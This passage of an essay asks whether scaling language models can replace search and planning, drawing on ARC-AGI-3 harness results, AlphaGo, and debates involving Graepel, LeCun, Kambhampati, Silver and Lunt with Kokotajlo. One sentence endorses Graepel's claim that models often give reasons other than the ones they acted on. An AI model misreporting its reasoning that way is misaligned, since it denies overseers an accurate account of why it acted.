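ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, provides a rare measurement of what the software around a network adds. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out what the actions do, work out the goal and then reach it. People can solve every game, but no leading AI model scored above 1% when the benchmark was released.

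In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the program that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and decides how much of the earlier text stays in its input. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the earlier text. Both results came out on the same day and used the same network, so the 37-point difference came from the harness.

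Managing text preserves the state. Unlike tree search, it doesn't generate moves or compare their outcomes. In a game with unknown rules, the state includes what the player has learned about them, and a model has to relearn this if its earlier notes drop out of its input. Written reasoning also depends on its earlier text staying in the input. A network that needs good notes to plan is closer to the proposal than one that needs a search tree, but it still depends on a program that someone wrote to manage those notes.

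OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. That score shows how well the model infers rules and goals with a generic harness, while the higher score shows what it can do when its developer also designs the memory.

DeepMind separated the effect of search from that of the network in AlphaGo Zero by entering the same network in a tournament with and without search. Nobody outside the companies can make this kind of comparison for the mathematical results. The developers haven't published how many layers the models have, what data they were trained on, how long they reasoned, how many attempts failed, or what other programs selected and checked their work, so outsiders can't determine whether to credit depth, data, written reasoning or outside search. An equivalent test for mathematical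 proofs would run the same model on problems it had not seen, once with a single attempt and no tools, and again with the full system.

### Separate planners and verifiers

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main authors, thinks that search is what language models lack. He made this argument in *MIT Technology Review*, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered it in *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026). His example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The policy network estimated only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human professional would play it, so AlphaGo would have passed it over on intuition alone. The search found that it led to a better position.

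Graepel says a chain of thought only repeats the same word prediction for longer. He wants a system that keeps an explicit record of what it has confirmed, doubted and ruled out, with a separate judge that decides whether to believe each step. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, praised the article and said real reasoning must involve search, which language models can't do.

That last claim is too strong, since Searchformer and the Countdown models search in text. Move 37 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because training can build such discoveries into the policy. Graepel's claim that models often give reasons other than the ones they acted on is better supported, and it agrees with the four-in-a-row results.

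In the exchange reported by 机器之心, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto objected that Graepel's complaints apply to people too, since nobody can inspect a person's beliefs and people also invent reasons afterwards. Graepel answered that people reason much better with pen and paper, and better still when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud replied that giving language models similar tools would then count as real reasoning. By this point the two seem to agree that structure outside the network helps, but they differ over whether a new architecture is needed. Graepel has a stake in the answer because he left Google DeepMind to found a company on the idea that it is.

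Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues propose a more modest division of labour in their 2024 paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. A language model suggests plans, and outside verifiers check them and send back the errors. The Lean proof of the percolation result fits this pattern. The claim that language models can't plan looks weaker, since GPT-5 later solved about as many competition tasks as a strong classical planner, and the olympiad models wrote full proofs in prose. But those models did not guarantee correct answers, and people still had to read the proofs to check them.

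Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes LeCun's own plan for a simulator, a world model that compresses what it observes and predicts the effects of actions. This resembles MuZero's learned function g, extended from games to the physical world and eventually to business decisions. A robot using one such model moved objects it hadn't seen before. If the approach worked for organisations, it would give the hospital a simulator, but for now it handles only short, specific tasks.

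### Learning from experience and finding new insights

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, emphasizes where the data come from. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and Richard Sutton argued that systems that learn from human text will run out of things to imitate and should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more by working with Lean.

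The results so far support Silver's view where feedback is quick. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved through rewards for its own attempts, and the olympiad recipe works in much the same way. If Silver is right, more text would not be enough to replace search and planning, and the network would also need more practice. For the hospital, each attempt would take months to produce a result.

In 2025, a blogger named Lunt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed whether language models can find new ideas at all. In *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, Lunt defines shallow thinking as using known insights and deep thinking as finding new ones. Lunt argues that AlphaGo Zero did its deep thinking during training, when it played millions of games against itself, and that the finished network only applies what training discovered. In Lunt's view, language models have the same limitation, and to think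 deeply they would need to run the way AlphaGo Zero trained.

Lunt estimates that training AlphaGo Zero took 10 to 100 billion times as much computation as playing one game. This is roughly right if the network plays without search. The first training run had 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move, so it used about 8 billion times as many network evaluations as one such game. If the network searches as much during play as it did in training, the factor is only about 5 million. Lunt guesses that a language model capable of deep thinking would need at least a million times the computing power of GPT-4.5. Reaching that level would take about 17 years if computing power grew 2.25-fold a year, a rate Lunt takes from the AI 2027 Compute Forecast and calls aggressive.

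In the discussion of *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, Kokotajlo replied that chains of thought were probably sufficient, given enough training to use them well. If they weren't, companies would turn to recurrent models, and he expected all this within a decade. Lunt wrote that language models become about as smart as a shrimp outside familiar patterns. He accepted that almost any architecture would work at a large enough scale, but thought the necessary scale was out of reach.

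The results of 2026 favour Kokotajlo's forecast. Nobody had previously made the switch to richer number systems in the unit distance problem, and Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, wrote that the reason it works wasn't obvious to any human. Each ingredient was already in the literature, which supports Lunt, but most human discoveries also combine known ingredients, and a definition of deep thinking that excluded this one would exclude many of those too. The results don't show that Kokotajlo was right about the cause, since nobody knows how much the chain of thought contributed.

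AlphaProof had also already done something close to what Lunt asked for. When it trains on variants of a single problem, it works the way AlphaGo Zero did during training. Lean makes this practical because it checks each attempt automatically. Lunt makes the related point that a physics system that had to build a particle collider to test its ideas could not learn as fast as AlphaGo Zero learned Go.

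Lunt proposed testing for deep thinking by generating random games with an exponential number of positions and enough structure to learn from, then asking a model whether the first player can force a win. He thought language models would so obviously fail that he saw no point in trying. ARC-AGI-3 is a milder version of this test, and Astra's score of 62.7% on the standard harness counts against the idea that models are helpless outside familiar patterns. But people solve all of its games, so none of them needs the vast exploration that Lunt's random games would.

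### Whether scale is enough

People who expect scaling to be enough can point to the trend. Transformer finds little hard evidence that making language models larger will stop working soon, and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores took six months. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the age of scaling has ended and the field needs new research ideas again.

Between 2024 and 2026, developers increased the size of their models, the amount of reinforcement learning, the length of written reasoning and the number of copies working together. The mathematical results support scaling if it means all of these. The claim that networks can replace planning is only about growth in the network, and these results can't support it until someone separates the effect of that growth from the effects of the other changes.

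Larger networks and more data also don't provide a score for problems that lack one. When a critic on X dismissed Graepel's article, Graepel asked whether language models were reliable in fields where nobody can verify the answer, and whether the critic would let one decide his medical treatment. The critic conceded that they weren't reliable enough yet, but blamed current reinforcement learning methods rather than the architecture. The successes of 2026 can't settle that disagreement, because nearly all of them are in mathematics, programming and games, where a person or a program can eventually tell whether the plan worked.
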